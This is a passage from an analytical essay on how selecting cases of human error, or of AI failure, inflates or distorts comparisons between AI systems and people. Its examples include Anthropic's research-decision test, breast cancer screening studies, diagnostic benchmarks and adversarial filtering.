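Neither the 20% nor the 64% measures the AI's overall ability. If the quality of the AI's choices varied independently of the quality of the researchers' decisions, and Anthropic had identified exactly the best 40% of those decisions, an AI as good as the researchers overall would beat 20% of them.

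### From the two groups to all decisions

Together the two results allow a rough estimate of how Mythos Preview would do on research decisions in general. If s is the share of decisions that resemble the detours, and all the others resemble the strong moments, then

overall win rate = s × 64% + (1 − s) × 20%.

The model beats the researcher 24% of the time if one decision in ten is weak, and 42% of the time if half are. It reaches 50% only if about 68% of the researchers' decisions are weak, which would be surprising at a leading AI company. Opus 4.5, which beats the researcher 51% of the time on the detours, would reach 50% overall only if about 97% of decisions were weak.

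These estimates assume that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, which may be wrong because Anthropic gives it only as an approximate figure for several models. If Mythos Preview won 30% of the strong moments instead, 59% of decisions would have to be weak for it to reach 50% overall. The estimates also don't account for sampling error. At the favourable ends of both confidence intervals (72% and 27%), about 51% of decisions would have to be weak, and at the unfavourable ends (56% and 13%), about 86% would.

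The other assumption is that every decision is either a detour or a strong move. Anthropic picked detours for one test and strong moves for the other, but many research decisions are presumably neither. Nobody has reported how the models do on those decisions. The table below assumes that Mythos Preview wins half of them.

| Weak decisions | Middling decisions | Strong decisions | Overall win rate |
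|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 90% | 24% |
| 50% | none | 50% | 42% |
| 68% | none | 32% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 48% |

The last row shows how much the overall win rate depends on the missing group. If both of Anthropic's groups are extremes and most decisions lie between them, the model could be close to parity with the researchers. The 24% shows that a 64% win rate on detours is compatible with losing three-quarters of all decisions, but it isn't an estimate of the model's true win rate.

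Anthropic could better estimate how common weak decisions are, without running any new models, by reporting how many sessions it searched to find the 129 detours and roughly how many decisions each session contained. If a typical session has dozens of next-step decisions and at most one serious detour, weak decisions are much rarer than one in ten. Testing moments drawn at random from the same sessions would be better, because it would include middling decisions in their true proportion.

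### Does the test track progress between models?

Anthropic defends the test by calling the human choice a "useful yardstick to compare model performance over time". Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were compared with the same human choices at the same 129 moments, so selecting moments where the human erred doesn't by itself explain why one model scored higher.

The improvement of about 17 wins, from 66 to 83, is probably not luck either. Both models faced the same moments, so the confidence interval for the improvement depends on how often the judge gave them different verdicts. If the verdicts differed at 39 moments, with only Mythos Preview winning at 28 and only Opus 4.5 winning at 11, the interval runs from about 4 to 22 percentage points. If the two models' results were unrelated, it runs from about 1 to 25.

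But a higher score on detours doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. A program that always advised the researcher to stop and try something else would do well when the researcher was about to go wrong and badly when the researcher was right. A new model could therefore improve on the 129 detours just by suggesting a change of direction more often.

The 127 strong moments could show this if Anthropic reported each model's results on them separately. If Mythos Preview did at least as well there as Opus 4.5, its improvement on the detours would be good evidence of better judgment. If it did worse, it would have gained part of that improvement by giving up good decisions at the strong moments. When one decision in ten is weak, a gain of 13 points on the weak ones adds only 1.3 points to the overall win rate, and a loss of about 1.5 points on the strong ones would cancel it. The 127 strong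 moments are far too few to detect a loss that small.

The defence also assumes that the judge treats both models alike. AI judges can be biased, for example towards answers that resemble what they would have written, and Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model did the judging.

### Whose wrong turn was it?

The researchers in these sessions were using Claude Code, so a Claude model was involved in every detour. It may have proposed the wrong direction, agreed to it, or just carried it out. The test therefore includes only detours that the model in use at the time failed to prevent.

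Testing models on sessions where the human took a wrong turn puts the model used in those sessions at a disadvantage. Suppose researchers are about to take 100 wrong turns, and the model in the session talks them out of 60. The other 40 become test cases. A new model that is equally good but makes independent errors will propose a better step in about 24 of those 40, while the old model has already failed in all of them. The old model may do better when asked again, because some of its failures were due to chance, but it still starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability.

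Many of the sessions probably used Opus 4.5, at least in January. But some researchers may have been using an early version of Mythos Preview by the end of the period, since Anthropic asked its research teams in March how much that model increased their output. Any detour that Mythos Preview had failed to prevent would count against it. Splitting the results by the model used in each session would show how much this matters.

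In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far a researcher's choice depends on the AI agent they work with. The October 2026 test involved 50 professionals who analyse cause and effect in data. Each analysed a dataset with an agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would lean towards, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

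Participants went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. So asking Anthropic's researchers whose idea a detour was might not produce a reliable answer.

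The trial doesn't show that researchers follow Claude into mistakes 86% of the time. Both options were defensible, so the participants had little reason to resist, and Anthropic's researchers probably know their own models' weaknesses better than most people do. There is also some evidence that the person usually sets the direction of a session. In a June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A detour is closer to a planning decision. Still, the researchers were working with a Claude model when they made what Anthropic calls the human's choice, and both probably contributed to some of the 129 mistakes.

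### What became of the caveats

Press reports usually mentioned that the cases were human mistakes, but often left out how that affects the comparison. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* states that Anthropic looked at 129 suboptimal detours and that Mythos Preview suggested the better step in 64% of them. It omits Anthropic's warning about the comparison and the 127 strong moments. A caption says the chart shows how often models can "course-correct when humans make mistakes", but Anthropic had already identified the mistakes for the models.

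The mtslive newsletter *6/4* likewise explains that the researcher had made a mistake in each case and gives the 64% without the warning. A careful reader of either account could work out that the cases favour the AI, but not by how much. *The Capitalist's Conscience*, by the commentator saanyaojha, gives more context. It notes that Anthropic had picked moments with room for improvement, that the judge was itself a Claude model, and that this was not yet a clean "AI beats researchers" result.

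The best-known sceptics were replying to other parts of the article. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doesn't mention the test. It quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks the growing amount of AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful but not that it has made "a great leap". He may be right about the code, but that has no bearing on whether Claude chooses better next steps than researchers do.

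Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a new run of the test by early December 2026. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three other indicators for regular public reporting: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure that drew the headlines. A measure of who leads the work avoids selection on human error because it doesn't depend on finding mistakes, but it can't show whether the AI leads the work better than a person would.

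An outside assessment followed in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about open-ended choices like those in the 129 sessions. Outsiders also can't check all of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

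### Bugs that had already caused trouble

*When AI builds itself* contains another result based on human mistakes. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect. Anthropic retrospectively analyzed the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users. The company adds that the engineers who wrote the code are among the best in the world at building such systems, and that Claude is now catching mistakes they missed.

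These are the right cases for testing whether Claude can catch errors that got past the engineers. Catching a third of them is useful, because serious bugs do a lot of damage and the existing process had missed all of these. But Anthropic doesn't report false alarms. Suppose Claude caught 20 of 60 such bugs, and the engineers made 50,000 sound changes in the same period. If Claude wrongly objected to 1% of the sound changes, it would raise 500 false alarms, or 25 for every serious bug caught. At 10%, it would raise 250 for every bug caught. A reviewer that comments on everything would also catch more bugs in an analysis like this one, because whoever checks its comments already knows which bug to look for.

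Anthropic could probably answer this from its daily work. The reviewer already reads new changes, so the company could count how many of the reviewer's objections lead engineers to fix something and how many they dismiss.

The analysis also leaves out the bugs that human reviewers did catch, because those never caused an incident. Claude might have missed many of them. The result supports adding Claude's review to the human one, but it doesn't show that Claude could replace the human reviewers. That distinction matters at Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. As with the detours, some of the mistakes may not be purely human. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, so depending on when the incidents happened, Claude may have been catching the errors of earlier Claude models.

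The Decoder repeated the one-third figure without raising the question of false alarms.

### Failed decisions in drug development

Researchers can also use a collection of human failures to compare AI tools with one another, without a human score. *BioDecisionBench*, from the AI research tool company Elicit, consists of 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. They range from choosing a biological target for a drug to designing a clinical trial.

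One case is about the time of day when cancer patients receive immunotherapy. A 2021 study found that patients treated earlier in the day survived longer. Researchers later planned at least 13 randomised trials to test this, and the first reported positive results but was then retracted. The task is to write an analysis and a decision memo on whether to change scheduling or fund a trial. The scoring guide lists 31 risks and limitations that a good answer should cover. One is that patients who live near a hospital tend to get earlier appointments and may also receive better care in general.

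Three AI models scored every answer, and Elicit averaged their scores. Its own research agent scored 76.6%, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7% and 66.3%, and three specialised science tools scored between 45% and 49%. Elicit also compared the tools pair by pair on the same tasks. Its agent scored higher than Claude Opus 5 in 70.6% of comparisons and lower in 15.6%, a win rate of about 78% if each tie counts as half a win. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the three judges. Elicit had not yet published the benchmark when it announced these results.

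Since no person takes the test, selecting human failures can't make the AI look better than people. It can still affect how the tools rank, for the same reason as in Anthropic's comparison between models. Every case is a decision that went wrong, so a tool can score higher by finding fault. The scoring guide for the immunotherapy task requires the answer not to recommend switching to earlier treatment, so a tool that opposed every proposal would meet that requirement.

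In Elicit's agent, one model writes an answer, another criticises it using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first revises it. In preliminary tests without this step, the agent did no better than the other tools. Criticism evidently helps on cases of faulty reasoning, and it may well help in general. But if a tool led a company to drop a good drug, BioDecisionBench couldn't measure that harm, because it includes no sound decisions. Adding some successful decisions, without telling the tools which were which, would show whether the extra criticism also leads to good decisions being rejected.

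Elicit makes one suggestion about a human decision, the FDA's June 2023 approval of a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Peter Marks, a director at the FDA, approved the therapy largely because it made patients' cells produce a substitute for the missing muscle protein. The therapy later failed to meet the main goal of its trial, and two people who took it died of liver failure. Elicit's agent explained better than the other tools why the protein might be a poor guide to whether patients benefit, and the company writes that the agent's answer could potentially have saved the patients who died. But the agent answered after the outcome was public, while four FDA review bodies had opposed approval without knowing the outcome, and Marks overruled them.

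## Missed cancers and late diagnoses reviewed afterwards

Breast cancer screening gives researchers new cases of suspected human error every year. Women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every one to three years depending on the country, and radiologists recall those whose images look suspicious. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear result but before the next screening is due, for example because the woman notices a lump. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, counted 1,812 interval cancers and 5,977 cancers found by screening in about a million examinations from Norway's national programme.

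Interval cancers are convenient for testing AI because the diagnosis is certain and the hospital still has the earlier mammogram the radiologists saw. Researchers can run an AI system on that image and check whether it flags anything. But these women are in the test because screening didn't find their cancer, so the human score is zero before the AI is run, as with the hospital's 20 files. Unlike those files, many interval cancers aren't human errors. Some are fast-growing tumours that weren't there at screening, and others don't show up on a mammogram.

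### Alarms on healthy women

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 20 of them later have an interval cancer. An AI system rereads all the images and flags 30% of those 20 women and 10% of everyone else. It catches 6 cancers and raises about 1,000 false alarms, or 166 for each cancer it catches. (This treats all the other women as healthy.)

A researcher who collected only the 20 interval cancers would see the 6 that the system flagged but none of its false alarms. The result would be the same 30% for a much better system that flagged 1% of healthy women, and for a useless one that flagged 30% of all images at random.

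The 10% in this example is realistic. *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Bahl, Langarica and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial algorithm on 3D mammograms taken before 224 interval cancers. The algorithm scores each suspicious spot from 0 to 100, and a score of 10 or more counted as an alarm. It raised an alarm at the site of the later cancer in 73 cases, or 32.6%. The study counted only alarms at the exact site to avoid overestimating the algorithm, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers*.

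Bahl's team also ran the algorithm on 1,000 other examinations. It flagged 14% of the 333 from women whom radiologists had correctly cleared, and only 27% of the 333 from women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. So the algorithm would have added false alarms for some women and might have spared others a recall. Neither effect would be visible in the 224 interval cancers.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker signal in eastern Switzerland. The AI system gave 25.2% of 119 interval cancers a score of at least 50 out of 100, but it also scored 13.4% of a separate reference group without cancer that high. The researchers couldn't check whether the system had marked the right spot, and called for a representative sample that includes normal mammograms.

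The highest figure comes from a study whose abstract gives no such comparison. For *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), Tiffany Yu and colleagues at UCLA identified 148 interval cancers among nearly 185,000 screening mammograms. The AI tool rated each examination from 1 to 10, and ratings of 8 or more counted as flags. It flagged 76% of the earlier mammograms, according to UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025). It also flagged 69% of those on which the cancer was invisible, but marked the cancer's location in only 22% of those mammograms. The tool may flag a large share of all mammograms, or it may respond to general features of breasts at higher risk. Either way, a flag on the mammogram of a woman who later had cancer doesn't mean that the tool had found the cancer.

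A study can avoid the problem by starting from all the women screened. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 women from five UK screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 25.0% of the 336 interval cancers. It also flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the first radiologist or other trained reader. With these figures, a hospital has most of what it needs to weigh the interval cancers flagged against the additional false alarms.

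Even a carefully measured false-alarm rate may not last. Kelly's team later ran the system at two services without affecting patients' care. It initially flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, roughly twice the rate in the older data, and the researchers had to adjust the threshold.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

In the UK, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where colleagues make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall. An AI alarm therefore helps a woman only if the arbitrators accept it.

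Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this step with Google's system and data from 45,602 women at two London centres. In one arm they kept the decisions of the two original readers. In the other they replaced the second reader with the AI. New pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases in both arms. The 136 interval cancers fared as follows:

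| | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) |
| One human reader and AI | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |

The AI doubled the number of interval cancers flagged before arbitration, but after arbitration the gain was only 4 women. The arbitrators had grounds for some of their rejections. Among the cancers that the AI flagged and they rejected, including those found at the next screening, 84 had a known location, and the AI had marked only wrong places in 36 of them. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, cutting the share of women without cancer who were flagged from 11.8% to 3.2% in the AI arm and from 8.7% to 3.5% in the human arm.

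In the human arm, new arbitrators reviewed disagreements between the same two readers and recalled the 8 women whose cancers the original screening had missed. This is a partial second-human control, because new people made the last decision but not the first. It changes the comparison on missed cancers from 12 against zero to 12 against 8. With so few women, the difference between 12 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

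### Which cancers did the radiologists miss?

Radiologists go back to the old images to separate human errors from tumours that nobody could have seen. In an informed review, they know that the woman had cancer and where it was. Hovda, Hoff and colleagues (2021), in *True and Missed Interval Cancer in Organized Mammographic Screening*, compared the screening and diagnostic mammograms for 1,010 Norwegian interval cancers and classified each case by consensus. They judged that 24% had obvious signs at screening and counted these as missed. Another 28% had minor or unspecific signs, and 48% had no visible signs at screening.

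In a blinded review, the radiologists don't know which women had cancer, and a mixed review also includes images from women who stayed healthy. Reviews also differ in whether radiologists decide alone or together, and in how many of them must find the images suspicious before a cancer counts as missed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers counted as missed ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the review method.

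Informed reviewers know where to look, so hindsight bias may make a faint shadow seem obvious. Blinded reviewers may instead mark anything unusual, because they expect a test set to contain cancers. Five radiologists had this problem when they reviewed 239 examinations from To-Be 1, a Norwegian trial of 3D mammography. The set contained 19 examinations from before an interval cancer, 91 from before a cancer found at the next screening, 90 from women who stayed healthy and 39 false positives (women the programme had recalled who didn't have cancer).

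Each of the five radiologists read the images without knowing the outcomes and gave a score from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). A cancer counted as missed if at least two of them scored it 2 or higher, although a 2 only means "probably benign". By that standard, the trial had missed 2 of the 19 interval cancers and 39 of the 91 next-round cancers (43%). But 43 of the 90 healthy women (48%) and 35 of the 39 false positives also received such scores from at least two radiologists. If the set had contained only cancer patients, the 43% would have looked like a serious failure by the original readers.

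The same five radiologists then held an informed review, in which they counted only obvious findings at the site of the cancer. They classed 1 of the 19 interval cancers and 17 of the 91 next-round cancers as missed. These shares were lower than before, even though the radiologists now knew where the cancers were, because the criterion for a miss was stricter.

The label affects how good an AI system looks, even when the AI and the women are the same. Moshina and colleagues studied 46 interval cancers and no healthy women. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the cancers, or 35%. Reviewers thought the signs were clear enough for AI-assisted screening to have a good chance of catching the cancer in only 10 of those 16, or 22% of the total. If one counts only the obvious errors, the AI found 5, or 11% of the total.

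A mixed blinded review can also provide a human comparison for the AI. Subelack's team gave three experienced radiologists the earlier images of the Swiss women together with 90 normal ones. For 31% of the 119 interval cancers, the radiologists agreed after discussion that the woman should have had further tests. The AI gave 25% of these cancers a score of 50 or more, so the new radiologists recovered at least as many of their colleagues' apparent misses as the AI did at that threshold. The radiologists had the advantages of working as a group of three and knowing it was a study, and a full comparison would also need to match their false alarms with the AI's. Their result is still a much better starting point for comparison than that of the original readers, who caught none of these cancers.

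### Patients whose diagnosis came late

Researchers have tested language models on patients whose diagnosis was delayed. In an early example, *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations*, Shea, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the histories of six patients in Hong Kong, all aged 65 or over, whose diagnosis had taken more than a month. Allegretto, in *ChatGPT-4 can help improve disease diagnosis in complex cases*, reported that GPT-4's first choice was right for four of the six patients, a better result than the clinicians'. None of the six had been correctly diagnosed quickly, so the study couldn't show whether GPT-4 would have led anyone away from a correct diagnosis.

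*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* is a larger study of the same kind of patients. It covers 90 people, many of whom had been ill since infancy, with a median of 7.6 years between first symptoms and the end of their evaluation. One language model found the diagnosis in 13.3% of cases and another in 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for clinical review. The comparison is more informative because the selection of cases doesn't force the human score to zero. The low scores suggest that most of these cases are hard for models and clinicians alike. They are the right test for a clinic that sees only such patients, but they provide very little evidence of how the models would do with an ordinary chest infection.

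The results can look different when a study also includes patients whose doctors were right. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* concerns an older Japanese tool, AI Monshin, which takes a patient's history and lists possible diagnoses. The tool listed the final diagnosis in 5 of the 16 cases in which doctors had made a diagnostic error, and in 64 of the 122 cases in which they hadn't. If we count the doctors as wrong in the first group and right in the second, the tool did better than the doctors in 5 cases, worse in 58 and equally well in the other 75. A collection of only the doctors' errors would include the 5 cases in which the tool did better but leave out all 58 in which it did worse.

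As in Anthropic's research sessions, the AI may have contributed to some of the mistakes. The doctors were using AI Monshin when they saw these patients, and its list included the doctors' initial diagnosis in 4 of the 16 error cases.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a recent study, found diagnostic errors in 15% of adult inpatients who hadn't been selected for being at high risk. This suggests that a collection containing only errors would omit about 85% of such patients. If an AI system corrected 60% of the errors, it would improve on the original diagnosis in 9% of all cases. But if it also got more than about 11% of the other patients wrong, it would introduce more errors than it corrected. An earlier US study with similar methods found errors in only 7% of inpatients, perhaps partly because it defined errors more narrowly.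 As with missed cancers, the size of the collection depends on what reviewers call an error. Malpractice claims would be even more selective, since a patient must also believe that the error did harm and decide to pursue a claim.

Some researchers plant errors in medical notes instead of looking for real ones. This removes the selection on human error when clinicians take the same test, because nobody chose the notes for those clinicians' mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) includes such a comparison. GPT-5 flagged nearly all the errors, but one of the two doctors was better than the models at correcting them overall. These results, broken down by type of error, cover only notes that contained an error, so they don't show how often GPT-5 flagged a correct note.

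*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) proposes testing models on pairs of notes that differ by a single sentence, one with a planted error and one without. A model that always answers "error" would score 100% on a collection of faulty notes and 50% on all the notes, but zero if it had to judge both notes in a pair correctly to earn a point. The same approach would work for real mistakes if each missed diagnosis could be paired with a similar case in which the doctor was right.

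### How many alarms are worth a caught cancer?

Past misses are still the right cases for testing whether AI could catch cancers that people miss. A random sample of 1,000 Norwegian mammograms would contain about two interval cancers, too few to learn anything about them. A collection of several hundred interval cancers can show which kinds of tumour an AI system detects. A screening programme also needs to know how many other people the system would flag.

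The large Norwegian study provides it. Hovda's team set the AI's threshold so that it flagged a fixed share of the million examinations, from 1% to 10%. From their counts one can work out how many false alarms there were for each interval cancer that the AI flagged:

| Share of all examinations flagged | Interval cancers flagged | False alarms per interval cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 147 (8%) | 42 |
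| 2% | 265 (15%) | 59 |
| 3% | 344 (19%) | 74 |
| 10% | 692 (38%) | 138 |

The last step, from the 3% threshold to the 10% threshold, adds the most false alarms per additional cancer flagged. It flags 348 more interval cancers and adds about 70,000 false alarms, or roughly 200 for each additional cancer. Someone who had data on only the 1,812 interval cancers would see the share flagged double from 19% to 38% and might well choose the 10% threshold.

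The burden looks manageable at the 1% threshold, because an alarm in Norway first leads to a discussion between radiologists, who decide whether to recall the woman. Sending all the flagged examinations to that discussion would have increased the share discussed from 8.8% to 9.2%, or by about 4,000 examinations. The radiologists would then have reviewed again 96 women with interval cancers whom neither of them had flagged. As in the London study, the radiologists would presumably have recalled only some of these women.

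In live screening, using AI does not necessarily increase recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pools six studies that reported recall rates with and without AI. The rate with AI was 0.95 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). Recalls fell in some programmes and rose in others, apparently depending on the threshold and on how radiologists settled disagreements.

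Some evidence also suggests that flags on old images are followed by extra detections in practice. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, report that their AI system flagged 41.2% of interval cancers in three UK regions. In an earlier study, the system flagged 24.7%, and the same sites found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women when they began using it as an additional reader. Based on such results, Oberije's team expect about 1.2 more per 1,000 in the three regions. But their data included only 1.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and 41% of those is about 0.5. Even allowing for incomplete follow-up, many of the additional cancers would probably otherwise have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never.

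Rereading old mammograms can't show how many women would benefit from an earlier diagnosis. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, an article on a 2026 review, gives a range of about 5% to 78% for the share of interval cancers that AI might detect, and stresses that none of these estimates is a proven reduction in interval cancers. To measure a reduction, researchers have to screen some women with AI and others without it and compare interval cancers in the two groups, as the Swedish MASAI trial did.

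## Test sets chosen for difficulty, for AI failure or for human agreement

Researchers include interval cancers in a test because screening didn't find them. They also build tests from cases that would be hard for any doctor, whether or not a particular doctor got them wrong. A common source is the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes records of conferences where an expert reasons through a puzzling case before learning the diagnosis.

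### Cases that are hard for doctors

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft turned 304 of these cases into interactive exercises to compare AI with physicians. The physician or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and test results. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. Another model grades the diagnosis. When doctors graded 112 diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with this model on only five, and they thought it had been too strict on four of those.

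Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. On average they were right 19.9% of the time, and the best physician was right 41% of the time. Microsoft's system, in which OpenAI's o3 model simulates a panel of five doctors with different roles, was right on up to 85.5% of all 304 cases. The different case sets don't explain the physicians' lower accuracy, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

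The 304 cases are consecutive, so Microsoft didn't favour its own system by picking among them. But the journal had already selected them, because it chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value. It presumably noticed some of the patients because their own doctors had been puzzled. The 21 physicians were new to the cases, as in a second-human control, so their score doesn't include the original doctors' bad luck.

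Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of cases is unlike that in any real clinic. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. A system that tends to diagnose rare diseases would do well on the journal's patients but might send many healthy people for scans and biopsies. The study did track the cost of tests, which discourages indiscriminate testing, but it can't show how many needless tests patients with nothing seriously wrong would get.

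Suppose one patient in a hundred at a clinic is as puzzling as a journal case, and the AI diagnoses 85% of those patients correctly while the doctors diagnose 20%. Averaged over all patients, this 65-point lead gives the AI an advantage of only 0.65 points. If the AI were 0.7 points less accurate than the doctors on the other 99% of patients, the doctors would be more accurate overall.

### What the physicians had to do without

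The physicians' working conditions are a separate problem from the choice of cases. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases and their solutions are on the internet. The physicians couldn't consult colleagues either. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

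The AI and the physicians had the same case information and neither searched the web, so in that sense the baseline was matched. But the language model was trained on much of the medical literature, while the physicians had to work without the references they normally rely on. The 85.5% also comes from a configuration that runs several simulated panels on each case and uses another panel to choose the final diagnosis. The closest human equivalent would be several teams of doctors. Pooling helps people too, as it did for the physicians in the study by Zöller and colleagues.

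Researchers could separate the two effects by testing doctors with and without their usual resources, on both journal cases and ordinary ones. Of these four combinations, Microsoft tested only doctors without those resources on journal cases. If doctors with colleagues and reference works had got 60% of the journal cases right, the restrictions would account for about 40 points of the 66-point gap between the doctors and the AI. The remaining 26 points would be a real advantage for the AI on journal cases, but we still wouldn't know how it compares with doctors on ordinary ones. Finding that out requires a sample of ordinary patients, such as the emergency patients that Brodeur and colleagues used.

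### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers described this problem decades ago. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, argued that many diagnostic tests had disappointed doctors after a promising start partly because researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of patients. This error, called spectrum bias, arises when the patients in a study differ from those on whom doctors will use the test, for example in how advanced their disease is. A blood test may detect nearly all advanced colon cancers but miss many early ones, which doctors most want to find.

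Case-control studies are especially prone to this bias because researchers recruit one group known to have the disease and another known not to have it. This often leaves out the uncertain patients, for whom doctors need the test. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) compared case-control studies with studies of ordinary clinical patients. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. The ratio was three times as high in the case-control studies (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

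A test that gives the right result for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, because the odds of a positive result are 4 to 1 among the sick and 1 to 4 among the healthy. If a case-control study triples that ratio to 48, the test appears to be right for about 87% of each group.

*Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes et al., 2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies and found a larger inflation, by a factor of 4.9, in those that compared severe cases with healthy people. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no inflation.

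Case-control studies tend to make a test look good because the sick patients are obviously sick. The journal's patients are hard to diagnose, so the physicians and the AI probably both scored lower than they would in a clinic. The effect on the gap between them depends on why the cases are hard. If the disease is rare, a model trained on text about thousands of rare diseases has an advantage over a generalist who has never seen one. If the patient gives a confused account of the symptoms, or has a rash that is difficult to describe, the doctor may have the advantage. Microsoft's exercise gave the physicians and the AI the findings as clear written text, so it had little of this second kind of difficulty.

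### Questions that AI models got wrong

Adversarial filtering automates selection on AI failure: a program removes from a test whatever a chosen model, called the adversary, finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined a version that works as follows:

1. The adversary converts each question into a list of numbers that summarises it.
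2. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random set of practice questions, try to predict the answers from these numbers.
3. The program removes every test question that enough of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. It repeats the process until there are few easy questions left to remove.

They ran this procedure with 18 different adversaries on four tests of English comprehension. On one, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. When the strongest model was the adversary, no model scored more than 45% on the remaining questions, where guessing would score about 33%.

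The filtering lowered some models' scores more than others'. When Phang and colleagues used one model to filter a test and then ranked all 18 models, the model used for filtering nearly always fell several places and never rose. The rankings also changed depending on which model was used, partly because the scores after filtering were so close that a few questions could reorder them.

A similar pattern appeared when people wrote questions to fool the language model RoBERTa-Large. It scored well below chance on these questions, while most other models scored about the same as chance. RoBERTa-Large had answered the questions wrongly when they were collected, and a retrained copy repeated many of its mistakes. The other models were answering the questions for the first time, as the AI was with the hospital's 20 files.

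Adversarial filtering also tends to keep questions on which people disagree. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each question. The stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed about the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be difficult or ambiguous, and others may have the wrong answer in the key.

Wrong answer keys are a particular danger because they make a model's correct answers look like failures. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 9,500. A filter that keeps only the model's apparent failures would keep 1,900 questions with correct keys and, assuming the model never repeats the key's mistake, all 500 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to 21%. An expert who answered those 500 questions correctly would also lose points, so selecting on AI failure can lower the human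 score too.

### *Humanity's Last Exam*

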